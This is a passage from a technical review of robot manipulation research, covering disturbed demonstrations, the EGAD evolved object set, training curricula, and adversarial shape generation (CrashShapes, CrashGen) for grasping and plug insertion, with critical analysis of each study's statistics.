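| Fruit or plate moved during the attempt | 0% | 88% |
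| One camera blacked out | 0% | 55% |

Ordinary demonstrations with the fruit in more places might have closed much of the large gap in undisturbed success, so the gap does not show that disturbances were necessary. In the ordinary demonstrations, the fruit lay near the centre of the table and the table's height never changed, while the disturbed demonstrations covered the whole table at several heights. With the fruit near the centre at the standard height, the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations picked it up every time and placed it in 80% to 100% of attempts, but the policy always failed when the fruit lay elsewhere.

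The same problem affects the test in which a person moved the fruit or the plate. The fruit started at positions all over the table, and the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations failed there even when nothing moved, so its 0% score is little evidence of how it handles disturbances. The other policy's 88% is a strong result, but the disturbances resembled those in its training data, so the score shows same-adversary robustness.

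Blacking out a camera was a kind of disturbance the policy had not seen in training, so this test gives some evidence that its robustness extends to new disturbances. Huang and colleagues also report that the policy coped with tablecloths it had never seen and could take fruit from a person's moving hand, but they give no success rates for these tests.

A policy trained on a fifth of the disturbed demonstrations averaged 65% success across the undisturbed and disturbed tests, while one trained on all the ordinary demonstrations averaged 24%. But in the undisturbed tests, both picked up the fruit in 50% of attempts. The smaller set helped more with placing and with moving objects.

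More variety can also cause problems for a small model. In an earlier trial with a different robot and a smaller policy, the gripper wavered back and forth when the target's height varied. The researchers suggest that the model was too small to learn from such varied demonstrations.

### Is the opponent necessary?

In a fifth of the demonstrations for *UniTacVLA* (2026), a system that combines touch with vision, a person disturbs the task and the operator corrects for the disturbance.

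*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the largest follow-up, compared policies trained on disturbed demonstrations with policies trained on about as many hours of ordinary ones. Three pairs of robot arms packed groceries, took apart LEGO structures and folded clothes. Across five tests of 20 attempts each, policies trained on disturbed demonstrations succeeded in 60 of the 100 attempts, compared with 19 for those trained on ordinary demonstrations. Successes rose from 4 to 12 in packing groceries and from 5 to 19 in the easier of the two LEGO tasks. In simulated packing, where a program introduced the disturbances instead of a person, the success rate rose from 54.7% to 69.7%.

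These tests had no adversary, so they are better evidence than the fruit experiment that undisturbed success improved. They measure whole tasks rather than single grasps, and part of the gain came from better second attempts. In one example, the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations kept trying the same failed grasp on a jar lying on its side. The other policy dropped the jar, then picked it up across its body and packed it.

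When data was scarce, training on disturbed demonstrations worked less well than training on ordinary ones. With about 40 minutes of simulated demonstrations, policies trained on ordinary ones had a 16.5% success rate on new tasks, compared with 6.0% for those trained on disturbed ones. With 1.3 hours of each, the disturbed demonstrations gave better results. Kshitiz and colleagues argue that varied starting positions would not be enough to teach recovery, but they did not test this by training a policy on such demonstrations.

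Random disturbances can produce similar gains. In *HyperSim*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated simulated demonstrations in which the target jumped to a new position as the gripper arrived. They call these demonstrations adversarial, but each shift and rotation was random. On a physical robot taking an object out of a deep bin, success within three attempts rose from 11 to 14 out of 20 when nobody moved the object. When a person moved it during the test, first-attempt success rose from 5 to 12 out of 20 for policies that had also learned from 35 human demonstrations. The jumps also spread the targets more widely across the bin, so, as in the fruit experiment, wider coverage might explain part of the gain.

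*Robotic Data Inoculation* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared random disturbances with learned ones. Both slightly altered the operator's commands while the operator steered the robot to record demonstrations. The learned disturbances came from a second policy that was trained during the recording. This policy was meant to help the operator finish the task, so it was not an adversary, but its clumsy early attempts also forced the operator to make corrections. The table shows how often robots trained to imitate the demonstrations succeeded in undisturbed tests.

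| Task | No alterations | Random | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threading a cable through a port | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Balancing two cubes on a third | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Removing a key from a keyboard | 63% | 69% | 72% |

Li and colleagues repeated the whole process, including the recording, at least five times for each task, so these comparisons are more reliable than those based on a single trained policy. The differences on the keyboard task are within the margin of error. On the other two tasks, the learned alterations helped more than random ones, even though the policy that chose them was trained to make the operator succeed.

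## Evolved object sets with controlled difficulty

An object's shape can make it hard to grasp even when nobody pulls or shakes it. To train or test a robot on such objects, researchers need to know how hard each one is. In 2020, Morrison and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on visual grasp detection and found that most researchers had tested on household objects they chose themselves. A robot that succeeded 90% of the time with one laboratory's objects might have done much worse with another's.

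Their alternative was EGAD, a set of evolved shapes that range from simple to complex and from easy to hard to grasp. The program that generated them did not consider how any policy performed, and it kept easy shapes as readily as hard ones. EGAD is therefore a graded set of objects rather than an adversary, and researchers can use it as a test or as a curriculum.

### Shapes from small networks

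Each EGAD object begins as a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that maps a point's coordinates to a single number. A program evaluates the network on a 25 × 25 × 25 grid and marks as solid every point where the number exceeds a threshold. It then wraps the solid part in a mesh of triangles and smooths it. If the result has several separate pieces, the program keeps only the largest. Finally, it removes features too fine for a 3D printer.

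The network receives the point's x, y and z coordinates and its distances from the centre and from each axis. A network that used only the height and the distance from the vertical axis would produce a round shape like a vase. Many EGAD objects are symmetrical because of these distance inputs. Morrison and colleagues consider this symmetry an advantage because the difficulty of a symmetrical object depends less on how it lies.

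The program makes new shapes by mutating the networks: adding or removing nodes and connections, or changing weights or the functions the nodes compute. It can also combine parts of two parent networks. A small change to a network can alter the whole object in a coherent way, for example by adding ripples along its length, whereas switching individual points on and off would mostly roughen the surface.

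### Scoring complexity and difficulty

The complexity score depends on how varied the surface is. On a flat patch, the triangles that meet at a vertex have angles that add up to 360 degrees. At the corner of a cube, three right angles meet and add up to only 270 degrees, which leaves a deficit of 90. At a saddle-shaped point, the angles add up to more than 360 degrees and the deficit is negative. For vertex j, where triangles meet with angles φᵢ, the deficit in radians is

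$$\Phi_j = 2\pi - \sum_i \phi_i$$

The program sorts the deficits into 512 bins, each about 1.4 degrees wide, and calculates the entropy of the result:

$$H = -\sum_b p(\Phi_b)\log p(\Phi_b)$$

Here p(Φ_b) is the share of vertices in bin b. On a sphere with a fine, even mesh, all vertices have nearly the same small deficit and fall into one or two bins, so H is close to 0. Ridges, dents and points spread the vertices over many bins and raise H. Earlier research found that this measure agrees well with people's intuitions about which shapes are complex.

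To measure how hard an object is to grasp, the program samples 100 antipodal grasps on it and scores each grasp with a robust version of the Ferrari–Canny measure. The object's score is the 75th percentile of these grasp scores, the value that a quarter of the grasps exceed, and a lower score means the object is harder to grasp.

This method measures how common good grasps are, not how good the best one is. Suppose an object has 10 grasps with a quality of 0.004 and 90 with a quality of 0.0006. Its score is 0.0006, close to the hardest that EGAD allows. If every grasp on a second object has a quality of 0.002, that object is rated much easier. Yet a robot that reliably finds one of the ten good grasps would hold the first object more firmly than the second.

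### Filling the grid

Morrison and colleagues divided the range of each score into 25 steps, which gives a grid of 625 cells. Complexity runs from 1 to 5 and grasp quality from 0.0005 to 0.004. Each cell holds up to four objects, so the grid holds at most 2,500.

They filled it with an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. Many evolutionary algorithms pursue a single goal and can get stuck on variations of one good solution. MAP-Elites keeps the best candidates in every cell of a grid instead. For EGAD, the best candidates are the shapes that least resemble the others. The program compares two meshes with a method that matches their overall structure regardless of size or rotation and gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The diversity score of a mesh m is its average distance from the k most similar meshes anywhere in the grid:

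$$\rho(m)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(m,m_i)\big),\qquad k=10$$

The search runs as follows:

1. Generate 100 random networks, turn them into shapes and place each shape in the cell that matches its two scores.
2. Draw a new population of 100 from the grid at random, then mutate and recombine their networks to produce new shapes.
3. Score the new shapes and place them in their cells.
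4. If a cell holds more than four objects, remove the one with the lowest diversity score, recalculate the scores and repeat until four remain.
5. Return to step 2, for 2,000 rounds and 200,000 shapes in total.

In an invented example, the program picks a smooth dumbbell from the grid and adds a node with a sine function to its network, which puts ripples along the handle. The new shape has a complexity of 3.0 and a grasp quality of 0.0018, so it goes in the 13th column from the simple end and the 10th row from the hard end. That cell already holds four shapes, with diversity scores of 0.15, 0.18, 0.21 and 0.24. The rippled dumbbell scores 0.19, so it replaces the shape that scored 0.15.

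In a later round, the program may pick the rippled dumbbell as a parent. If the next mutation deepens the ripples until few parallel faces remain, the offspring goes into a row for harder objects, perhaps into an empty cell. The search can therefore reach very difficult shapes even though it never rewards difficulty.

### What the grid covers

The finished collection has 2,331 objects and fills 93% of the grid. The gaps are mostly at the extremes, because the search found few very simple shapes that were hard to grasp and few very complex ones that were easy. For comparison, Morrison and colleagues placed two existing collections in the same grid, the set of models behind Dex-Net 2.0 and the YCB set of household objects with matching 3D scans.

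| Collection | Objects | Share of grid filled | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGAD | 2,331 | 93% | 0.19 |
| Dex-Net 2.0 | 1,497 | 37% | 0.11 |
| YCB | 78 | 3% | 0.19 |

EGAD's 93% is its number of objects divided by the 2,500 available places. By that measure, YCB's 78 objects could fill at most about 3%, so its figure mainly reflects its size. Dex-Net 2.0 is a more informative comparison because its 1,497 objects could have filled 60%. Many of them are simple containers, fruits and foods, and the complex ones are largely aircraft and chairs that resemble one another.

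An evenly filled grid doesn't represent the mix of objects a robot will handle at work. Kitchens and warehouses contain many boxes and bottles but few objects like those in the hardest corner of EGAD's grid. The review *Deep Learning Approaches to Grasp Synthesis* (2022) found that YCB was the most widely used set and noted that EGAD's objects lack semantic meaning. Researchers therefore can't use them to test whether a robot can pick up an object by its handle or hold it so that it pours.

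### The test with printed objects

For tests on physical robots, Morrison and colleagues selected 49 objects that cover the range of difficulty and complexity in a 7 × 7 grid. The letters A to G give the difficulty and the numbers 0 to 6 give the complexity, so A0 is the easiest and simplest object and G6 is the most difficult and complex. Anyone can print the set at a size that suits their gripper.

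The researchers tested the set on a Franka Panda arm with silicone fingertips and jaws that opened to 75 mm. The GG-CNN network chose the grasps. It takes a depth image and predicts, for every pixel, how good a grasp centred there would be, along with the angle and width of the jaws. The robot tried to grasp each object 20 times, making 980 attempts in total. An attempt succeeded if the robot lifted the object 40 cm above the table and held it.

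It succeeded in 58% of attempts. The rate fell from 69% on the seven easiest objects to 40% on the seven hardest, so the score, which comes entirely from simulated grasps, does predict real difficulty to some extent. It predicts less well for individual objects. With only 20 attempts each, chance can easily move a result by 20 percentage points, but Morrison and colleagues also found physical reasons for many of the exceptions:

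| Objects | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| C1, D1, E0 | Worse than expected | The network placed the fingers too high on the object |
| E0 | Worse than expected | The network gripped across the sloping sides instead of the flat ends |
| C2 | Often hard to grasp | Few of its good grasps are reachable from straight above |
| F5, G3 | Better than expected | The network set the jaws narrow enough to grip one part without hitting the others |
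| E5 | Better than expected | The silicone fingertips moulded themselves to the bumpy surface |

Some of these explanations concern the network and others the hardware. GG-CNN measured grasp depth from the surface at the grasp's centre, which was too shallow for rounded objects. It tended to grip across an object's long axis, probably because people had labelled mostly grasps of that kind in its training images. The fingertips were part of the hardware and would have helped any policy.

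GG-CNN was trained on the Cornell Grasping Dataset, which has 885 images of single objects on a table and about 8,000 hand-labelled grasps, and not on EGAD. The 58% therefore measures how well a policy trained on ordinary objects grasps evolved ones. It doesn't show whether training on evolved objects makes a robot better at grasping, which Morrison and colleagues left for future work.

A network with different training data had less trouble with the hard rows. *Evaluating Gaussian Grasp Maps for Generative Grasping Models* (2022) reports another 980 attempts on the same 49 designs, with a network trained on Jacquard, a simulated dataset of 54,000 images of 11,000 objects. The network's success rate dropped only slightly from row A to row G. The remaining failures mostly involved angled sides and raised edges, which make the objects difficult by design. The two experiments also used different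 cameras and grasping networks, so the larger dataset may not fully explain the difference in results.

Other researchers have also used EGAD mainly as a test. *GP-net*, by Konrad, McDonald and Villing, used the printed set to compare three grasping methods on a mobile robot.

### Practice on evolved objects

The most direct comparison between training on EGAD and training on household objects comes from in-hand reorientation rather than grasping. In *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation*, Chen, Xu and Agrawal (2021) trained a simulated five-fingered hand to turn objects to a target orientation. They trained some policies on 2,282 EGAD objects and others on 78 YCB objects, most of which they had to shrink to fit the hand. They then tested each policy on the other set. The table shows the success rates with the palm facing upwards.

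| Training objects | Tested on EGAD | Tested on YCB |
|---|---|---|
| EGAD | 96% | 69% |
| YCB | 96% | 80% |

Policies trained on 78 household objects from YCB handled the evolved EGAD shapes as well as policies trained on those shapes, but policies trained on EGAD did worse on the household objects than policies trained on YCB. The gap was wider when the policies received only the hand's joint positions, the object's position, and the rotation still needed. With these inputs, the policy trained on YCB succeeded in 96% of EGAD trials and 81% of YCB trials, compared with 92% and 60% for the policy trained on EGAD.

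The policy trained on YCB had an advantage in the YCB column because it was tested on the objects it had trained on. The other policy had the same advantage in the EGAD column, but the YCB-trained policy still did at least as well there.

Household objects were harder for this hand because they vary more in proportion. Long, small or thin objects accounted for 60% of the failures that Chen and colleagues examined on YCB, and knives and forks were the worst. Neither of EGAD's scores directly measures how long or thin an object is, so a collection can fill the whole grid and still include few objects shaped like cutlery for training a policy.

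These results are about turning an object in the hand, which is a different task from grasping it, and none of the policies used information about the object's shape. In the study's one result on picking things up, policies trained to lift objects from a table succeeded in 98% of attempts on EGAD and 90% on YCB. Each policy was tested only on the collection it was trained on, so these figures can't show which collection is better for training. But they do show that shapes chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty for a two-fingered gripper can be easier for a five-fingered hand than ordinary household objects.

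No study described here isolates the most relevant effect, which is whether training on EGAD makes a two-finger gripper better at picking up ordinary objects. A simulated experiment could use *ManiSkill2* (Gu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), which includes a task in which a robot arm picks up EGAD objects and moves them to a target, and a matching task with YCB objects. A researcher could train one policy on each collection, with the same number of objects and attempts, and test both on household objects that neither had encountered. A third policy, trained on randomly assembled shapes, would show whether EGAD's grading of objects had helped.

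### From easy objects to hard ones

With a graded collection, researchers can also present objects in order of difficulty, which is common in robot learning. The *Survey of Learning-based Approaches for Robotic In-Hand Manipulation* (2024) describes a robot that learned to fit objects into shaped holes, starting with simple objects and moving on to complex ones.

Kurkcu, Acar and colleagues (2022), in *GloCAL*, applied a curriculum to the 49 EGAD test objects, using a simulated Panda arm with two fingers. They ignored the labels from A to G and ordered the objects by how well the current policy could already grasp them. Their method works in rounds:

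1. Test the current policy 100 times on every object it has not yet learned.
2. Group the objects by success rate and choose the group with the highest average.
3. Train the policy on the middle object of that group until it succeeds in at least 75 of 100 attempts.
4. Starting from this policy, train separate policies for the other objects in the group.
5. Return to step 1 with the policy from step 3.

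With this method, the policy learned to grasp all 49 objects within 4 million simulation steps. In the same number of steps, it learned 41 when trained on objects in random order, and 41 or 42, depending on the settings, under a rival curriculum that favoured objects on which its reward was changing fastest. Extending the training to 6 million steps did not improve any of the alternatives.

The comparison with random order is not quite fair, because that method had to handle every object with a single policy, while GloCAL could save a separate policy for each. The rival curriculum could also save several policies, so its result is a better benchmark. When Kurkcu and colleagues changed GloCAL to choose a random group in each round instead of the easiest one, it learned only 10 objects. Order matters within GloCAL because a policy that starts with a group it cannot grasp has few successes to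 learn from. But the random-order method learned four times as many objects, so the low figure may reflect GloCAL's dependence on a good start more than the value of curricula in general.

The experiment did not test grasping of everyday objects. The policy received a code for each of the 49 objects instead of a view of its shape. The researchers tested it on the same 49, and it had no way to recognize any other object.

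A curriculum that ignores difficulty provides stronger evidence for ordinary objects. *UniDexGrasp++* (Wan, Geng and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated five-fingered hand on more than 3,000 objects from 133 categories. Its curriculum starts with the most typical combination of object and position, then expands to 300 typical examples, then 900, and finally the whole set. The table gives the success rates of policies that received exact information about the object's position and movement.

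| Training | Training objects | New objects, familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 30.5% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Widening by category | 79.4% | 74.3% | 70.8% |
| Widening by shape and position | 82.7% | 76.8% | 74.2% |

With a curriculum, undisturbed success on new objects rose by about 50 percentage points. Some of this may reflect extra training, since each stage of the curriculum had its own allowance of simulation steps. The gain is still far larger than any from the pulling and shaking adversaries, though it also started from a much lower success rate. A five-fingered hand has so many joints to coordinate that a policy facing thousands of objects at once may rarely succeed, whereas a policy that has mastered one object has a working grasp to adapt. A curriculum probably helps less with a planar two-finger grasp, which has only three parameters.

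Wan and colleagues did not compare their curriculum with one that goes from easy to hard objects. The small difference between the last two rows suggests that the choice of examples matters less than starting with a few and adding more.

A task can also be made harder without changing the objects. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated hand to rotate objects with its palm facing down, without dropping them. They began with weak, reversed gravity and moved it step by step to normal gravity, which raised success on the YCB objects from 45% to 67%. Graded difficulty clearly helped with these household objects, but the grading applied to gravity, not shape.

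### The limits of a fixed score

EGAD's difficulty score applies to grippers with two opposing fingers, and Morrison and colleagues note that other hands would need a different method of sampling grasps. The score also counts grasps from directions that a particular robot may be unable to use. For example, object C2 has few good grasps from straight above, so it's harder for a robot that can only reach down than for one that can approach from the side.

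The difficulty score also depends on size. When Morrison and colleagues calculated it for three objects at a range of sizes, it rose and fell differently for each, so one object can be easier than another when both are small but harder when both are large. To keep the scores comparable, they scaled every object so that its smallest dimension was at most 80% of the gripper's opening, or 60 mm for the jaws in their test. Household objects come in sizes set by their manufacturers. Their complexity scores would be the same at any size, because scaling a mesh doesn't change its angles.

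Most importantly, a fixed difficulty score doesn't reflect which objects are hard for the current policy. GG-CNN did badly on C1, from the easier half of the set, and well on G3, from the hardest row. A curriculum that ran from A to G would move past C1 early and later train on G3, which the network could already grasp. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* suggests adjusting the schedule to the policy's success rate, as GloCAL does, while continuing to include some earlier cases.

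In *T(R,O) Grasp++*, Fei, Xu and colleagues (2026) compiled about half a billion simulated grasps of 53,675 objects with eight robotic hands. They rated each object's difficulty by the number of training steps a policy needs to grasp it reliably. This rating can reflect problems that a score based on sampled grasps leaves out, such as good grasps that are hard to find or hard for the fingers to reach. They also rated each scene's clutter by how closely other objects surround the target. Their system succeeded in 80% of the least cluttered scenes and 75% of the most cluttered.

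Fei and colleagues use these ratings to make tests more informative, not to choose the order of training objects. The ratings also depend on the policies used to produce them, and a policy with different sensors or experience may struggle with other objects. To keep challenging a particular policy as it improves, a generator has to test that policy and search for shapes it fails to grasp.

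## Retraining on objects made to defeat the current policy

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator of this kind. The generator starts with an ordinary object that a trained policy handles well and searches for a plausible change of shape that makes the policy fail. The researchers call the resulting object a CrashShape. "Red-teaming" is a security term for attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A fixed set of objects such as EGAD can't target a policy in this way.

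A CrashShape can also serve as training data. The team trained policies further on the shapes that had defeated them, a step they call blue-teaming. In the 2025 paper, they did this only with policies that push a USB plug into a socket. They attacked a grasping network in the same way but didn't retrain it. Goel retrained it in a later thesis.

### The search for a CrashShape

The program represents an object as a mesh of triangles and changes its shape by moving some points on the surface, called handles, while keeping others, called anchors, fixed. To choose the handles, the researchers used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. They gave it four views of the object with numbered points on it. For a bowl, the model suggested moving points to widen or narrow the rim, change the profile of the side, or alter the depth. The researchers then prompted it to rank its suggestions,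 first by whether similar objects exist in the real world and then by how likely they were to cause difficulty for the policy. The model sometimes chose poor handles for USB plugs, so the researchers also selected handles manually.

Moving only a few points would leave spikes in the surface, so the program gives every triangle a 3 × 3 matrix, called a Jacobian, that describes how the triangle stretches and turns. It finds the vertex positions that best fit all the matrices while the anchors stay in place, then adjusts the matrices until the handles come close to their targets. This spreads the change smoothly over the surrounding surface. One deformation takes about 22 seconds.

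If M is the original mesh, θ the movements of the handles, D_θ(M) the deformed mesh and J the success of policy π on it, the search looks for

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta:\ D_\theta(M)\in\mathcal{G}(M)} J\big(\pi, D_\theta(M)\big)$$

where G(M) is the set of plausible deformations. The simulator reports only how well the policy did, not how a slightly different shape would have changed the result. The search therefore has no gradient to follow and works by trial and selection:

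1. Generate ten random sets of small handle movements.
2. Change about half of the movements in each set at random and build the ten deformed objects.
3. Run the frozen policy on each object many times in simulation, from varied starting positions.
4. Keep the sets that gave the lowest success and copy them to make the next ten.
5. Return to step 2. After ten rounds, take the worst shape found.

This takes between half an hour and four hours for each object on one graphics card. The method doesn't need access to the policy's internals, so it works on any policy that a simulator can run. *AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead uses mechanics to deform an object in ways that weaken a given grasp. The deformations increase the turning force of gravity and reduce the grasp's resistance to disturbances.

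### How much damage the shapes do to grasping

The grasping tests used Contact-GraspNet, a network that proposes grasps from a cloud of 3D points measured by depth cameras. Goel and colleagues chose 22 YCB household objects that it could grasp in at least 25% of simulated attempts. They tested each shape with 64 attempts. The robot had to lift the object, move it 10 cm sideways and back, and still be holding it afterwards, so a loose grasp counted as a failure.

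The worst shape found for each object reduced the grasp success rate by an average of 76.3% of its original value. At that rate, an object the robot had grasped 80% of the time would be grasped only 19% of the time. The shapes were not noticeably more complex than the originals. Their complexity, calculated from the angles at each vertex as in EGAD, typically rose by 0.041, about a quarter of one step (0.16) on EGAD's complexity scale. When the researchers limited the average distance the handles could move, complexity rose by only 0.002, but success still fell by 58.3%.

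The drops are somewhat inflated because the search reports the lowest of about 100 measured success rates, and some of those are low by chance. Suppose the robot grasps an object half the time and the deformations make no difference. With 64 attempts per shape, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, and the lowest of 100 independent measurements would typically be about 34%, which would look like a drop of nearly a third.

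The same bias affects the comparison with random deformation, so the difference between the two methods is more informative than either figure alone. Random movements of the same handles produced an average drop of 65.1%, 11 points less than the search did, so most of the drop didn't depend on the search. The paper compares the two methods only as ways to find failures, not as sources of training data.

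Physical trials give firmer evidence that the shapes are difficult. The researchers printed a mustard bottle and a screwdriver in plastic, each in its original and deformed shape, and a Franka arm tried to grasp each print 20 times. Success fell from 80% to 30% on the bottle and from 90% to 35% on the screwdriver. Selection can't explain these drops because the shapes were chosen before the trials, and the material can't because the originals were also plastic prints. Each drop is also too large to be plausibly due to chance (p < 0.005).

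These trials don't show whether the deformed bottle still had a good grasp that Contact-GraspNet missed. Retraining could teach the network to find such a grasp, but could not help if none existed. The search minimizes success and, unlike the regret-based adversaries of Huang and colleagues, is not penalized for making a task impossible. A simulation could resolve the question by sampling many grasps on each CrashShape, as EGAD's program does, and checking whether any of them hold the object during the shake.

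### Retraining the plug-insertion policies

In the insertion task, the robot holds a USB plug above a socket and has to push it in. The policy moves and turns the hand in small steps but doesn't open or close the fingers. Because it never selects a grasp, the results are only indirectly relevant to grasping. The grip still matters, though. In the failure the paper illustrates, the deformed plug turned in the gripper when it touched the socket.

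Goel and colleagues retrained two kinds of policy. The state-based policy receives the positions of the arm's joints and hand, a slightly inaccurate target position and the remaining distance to the target, but no information about the plug's shape. The point-cloud policy also receives 500 points on the surfaces in front of the robot, measured by several depth cameras.

The team first searched for shapes that defeated the trained policies. For the state-based policy they picked two CrashShapes, CS-1 and CS-2, and made a separate copy of the policy for each. Each copy then practised in simulation with its own CrashShape and the original plug. The point-cloud policy practised with five CrashShapes and the original plug together. If M̃ is the CrashShape and R the expected reward, the retraining of a state-based policy amounts to

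$$\max_{\pi}\ (1-w)\,R(\pi,M)+w\,R(\pi,\tilde M)$$

where w is the share of practice with the CrashShape, which Goel and colleagues do not state. Unlike a RARL adversary, the shape stays fixed while the policy learns, so the whole exercise is a single turn of the alternating game.

The policies learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each change to a policy small. Let ρ be the probability that the new policy takes an action divided by the probability that the old one took it, and let A be how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO maximizes

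$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Goel and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so there is no benefit to making a good action more than 20% more likely in an update. A few bad attempts are therefore less likely to erase an existing skill. Many small changes can still add up to a large one, which is a reason to keep the original plug in the retraining. Goel and colleagues also stopped the retraining early.

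The table shows the success rates before and after retraining. Each simulated rate comes from 128 trials, and each rate on the physical arm comes from 40 trials per shape.

| Policy and setting | CrashShape before | CrashShape after | Original plug before | Original plug after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-based, CS-1, simulation | 25% | 87.8% | 96% | 87.5% |
| State-based, CS-2, simulation | 45% | 93.8% | 96% | 96% |
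| Point-cloud, five shapes, simulation | 31.3% | 81.3% | 86% | 87.3% |
| State-based, CS-1, physical arm | 22.5% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| State-based, CS-2, physical arm | 55% | 82.5% | 90% | 95% |

Success on the CrashShapes rose by about 49 to 63 percentage points in simulation. On the physical arm, it rose by 67.5 points for CS-1 and 27.5 for CS-2. Chance is unlikely to explain either gain on the physical arm (p is about 0.02 for CS-2 and far smaller for CS-1).

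The failures didn't depend on errors in the simulator, since CS-1 and CS-2 also defeated the original policy on a physical arm. The benefits of retraining carried over too. The retrained policies had no further practice on the physical arm, which was an xArm 6 rather than the Franka used in simulation. The researchers caution that rigid plugs with millimetre tolerances may transfer better than other objects and tasks.

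The retrained policies could insert the deformed plugs, so the original policy had failed on a task that the same arm could do.

### The effect on the original plug

Goel and colleagues describe performance on the original plug as preserved, which fits four of the five rows in the table, where the changes are small enough to be chance. In simulation, however, the policy retrained on CS-1 dropped from 96% to 87.5% success on the original plug, so its failure rate roughly tripled. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. On the physical arm, the same policy made 34 successful insertions in 40, compared with 36 before retraining, but a difference of two is weak evidence of any change.

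Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the robot meets plugs like CS-1. Suppose they make up a share p of its work and the rest are original plugs. Using the simulated figures, retraining raises overall success if

$$62.8\,p > 8.5\,(1-p)$$

which requires p to be above 12%, or about one plug in eight. A factory that handles a single model of plug would do better with the original policy. The vision-language model's prompts asked for shapes with real-world counterparts, but nobody measured how common such shapes are, and the break-even point can't be compared with real use.

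The loss may have occurred because the state-based policy has no measurement of the plug's shape, so it can't simply insert the original plug one way and CS-1 another. If CS-1 needs a gentler approach that sometimes fails to seat the original plug, the policy has to compromise between the two. The point-cloud policy can detect differences between plugs, and it did no worse on the original after training on five CrashShapes. But the policy retrained on CS-2 has no measurement of shape and did no worse on the original either, so the loss could also be due to a difference between the two shapes or between two training runs.

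None of the policies clearly improved on the original plug. The state-based policy already succeeded 96% of the time, so it could gain at most 4 percentage points. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether training on adversarial shapes improves ordinary performance.

### One shape, one round

Each state-based policy was retrained on one CrashShape, then tested on that shape and on the original plug. The paper doesn't report how the policy retrained on CS-1 did with CS-2, or the reverse. The large gains are therefore evidence only of a narrow form of same-adversary robustness, because each policy was tested on the same CrashShape it was retrained on.

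The team had already printed both plugs, so testing each retrained policy on the other plug would have taken only 80 more attempts on the arm. The original policy inserted CS-2 in 55% of its physical trials. If the policy retrained on CS-1 had inserted it in 80%, it would have learned something useful about awkward plugs in general, whereas a rate of 40% would have meant that practice with one odd plug had made it worse at handling another.

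The evidence for the point-cloud policy has the same gap, since the 81.3% was measured on the five shapes it trained on. A researcher could retrain the policy on four of them, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each shape had been left out once. That would still be a mild held-out test, because all five shapes came from the same search on the same plug. Testing the policy on shapes made by a different method, or on a different kind of connector, would be a harder test.

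Running the red-teaming program again on the retrained policy would test whether the policy still has weaknesses as bad as the ones that retraining removed. This would take a few hours and would resemble the RARL tests, which attacked finished policies with new adversaries. Goel and colleagues do not report running this test.

Such a run matters because retraining can replace one weakness with another, as in the earlier example with three grasps. After retraining, the search that found CS-1 might find another shape that cuts success to 25%. The search took eight or nine rounds to halve the original state-based policy's success rate. If it took many more rounds against the retrained policy, or failed to halve the rate, the retraining would have removed more than one weakness.

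The paper also lacks two controls. Giving a policy the same extra practice with only the original plug would show how much of the gain came from longer training. Longer training is unlikely to explain a rise of 60 points on a plug the policy had never held, but it could matter for the small changes on the original plug. Retraining a policy on randomly deformed plugs would show whether the shapes had to come from a search.

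### CrashGen and the retraining of a grasping network

A search that takes hours for each object is practical for one plug but not for a general grasping policy, which needs practice with thousands of objects. For a collection the size of EGAD, a single round would occupy one graphics card for seven weeks to thirteen months. Retraining would then change the policy, and many of the shapes would no longer defeat it.

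*Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (Goel, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, replaces most of this searching with a generator called CrashGen. CrashGen is a diffusion model, a type of neural network that starts with random numbers and removes noise step by step until the result resembles its training examples. It was trained on handle movements that the slow search had already found to cause failures. Given the point cloud of a new object, CrashGen proposes movements likely to cause a failure on that object, and the same smooth deformation method as before turns them into a shape.

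This takes seconds instead of hours. At ten seconds per object, a collection the size of EGAD would take about six and a half hours. In simulation, CrashGen produced shapes that caused failures for more than 80% of objects it had not trained on, so failures must follow patterns that carry over from one object to another. One such pattern may be a narrowing where the gripper usually closes.

Goel then used CrashGen to retrain Contact-GraspNet, the grasping network that the 2025 paper had only attacked. Goel trained one copy of the network further on a mix of original objects and CrashGen's deformed versions, and a baseline copy on the originals alone. On held-out objects, grasp success for the copy trained on the mix was up to 21% higher than the baseline's in simulation and up to 30% higher on a physical robot.

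This is a better comparison than any in the plug experiments because the task is grasping, the test objects are new, and the baseline also had extra training. If both versions trained for the same amount of time, extra training can't explain the gain.

The thesis's abstract doesn't make clear whether the gains are in percentage points or relative to the original success rate. If the baseline grasped objects in 60% of attempts on the physical robot, a gain of 30 percentage points would raise its success rate to 90%, but a relative gain of 30% would raise it only to 78%. By the formula used for the 2016 study, detecting a rise from 60% to 90% takes about 29 independent attempts per condition, and detecting a rise from 60% to 78% takes about 100. The abstract doesn't report the number of attempts. "Up to" also indicates that these are the best of several results, so the typical gain was probably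 smaller.

The meaning of "held-out objects" matters even more. If they were ordinary objects in their original shapes, then practice with adversarial shapes raised undisturbed success, which is the benefit researchers hope for. If they were new objects that CrashGen had deformed, the result shows same-adversary robustness that extends to new objects. That would be broader than success on one plug, but it would be little evidence about picking up a normal bottle. The first reading is more natural, because the abstract also uses "held-out objects" for the objects CrashGen receives before it deforms them, though the wording allows for a test set that contained both.

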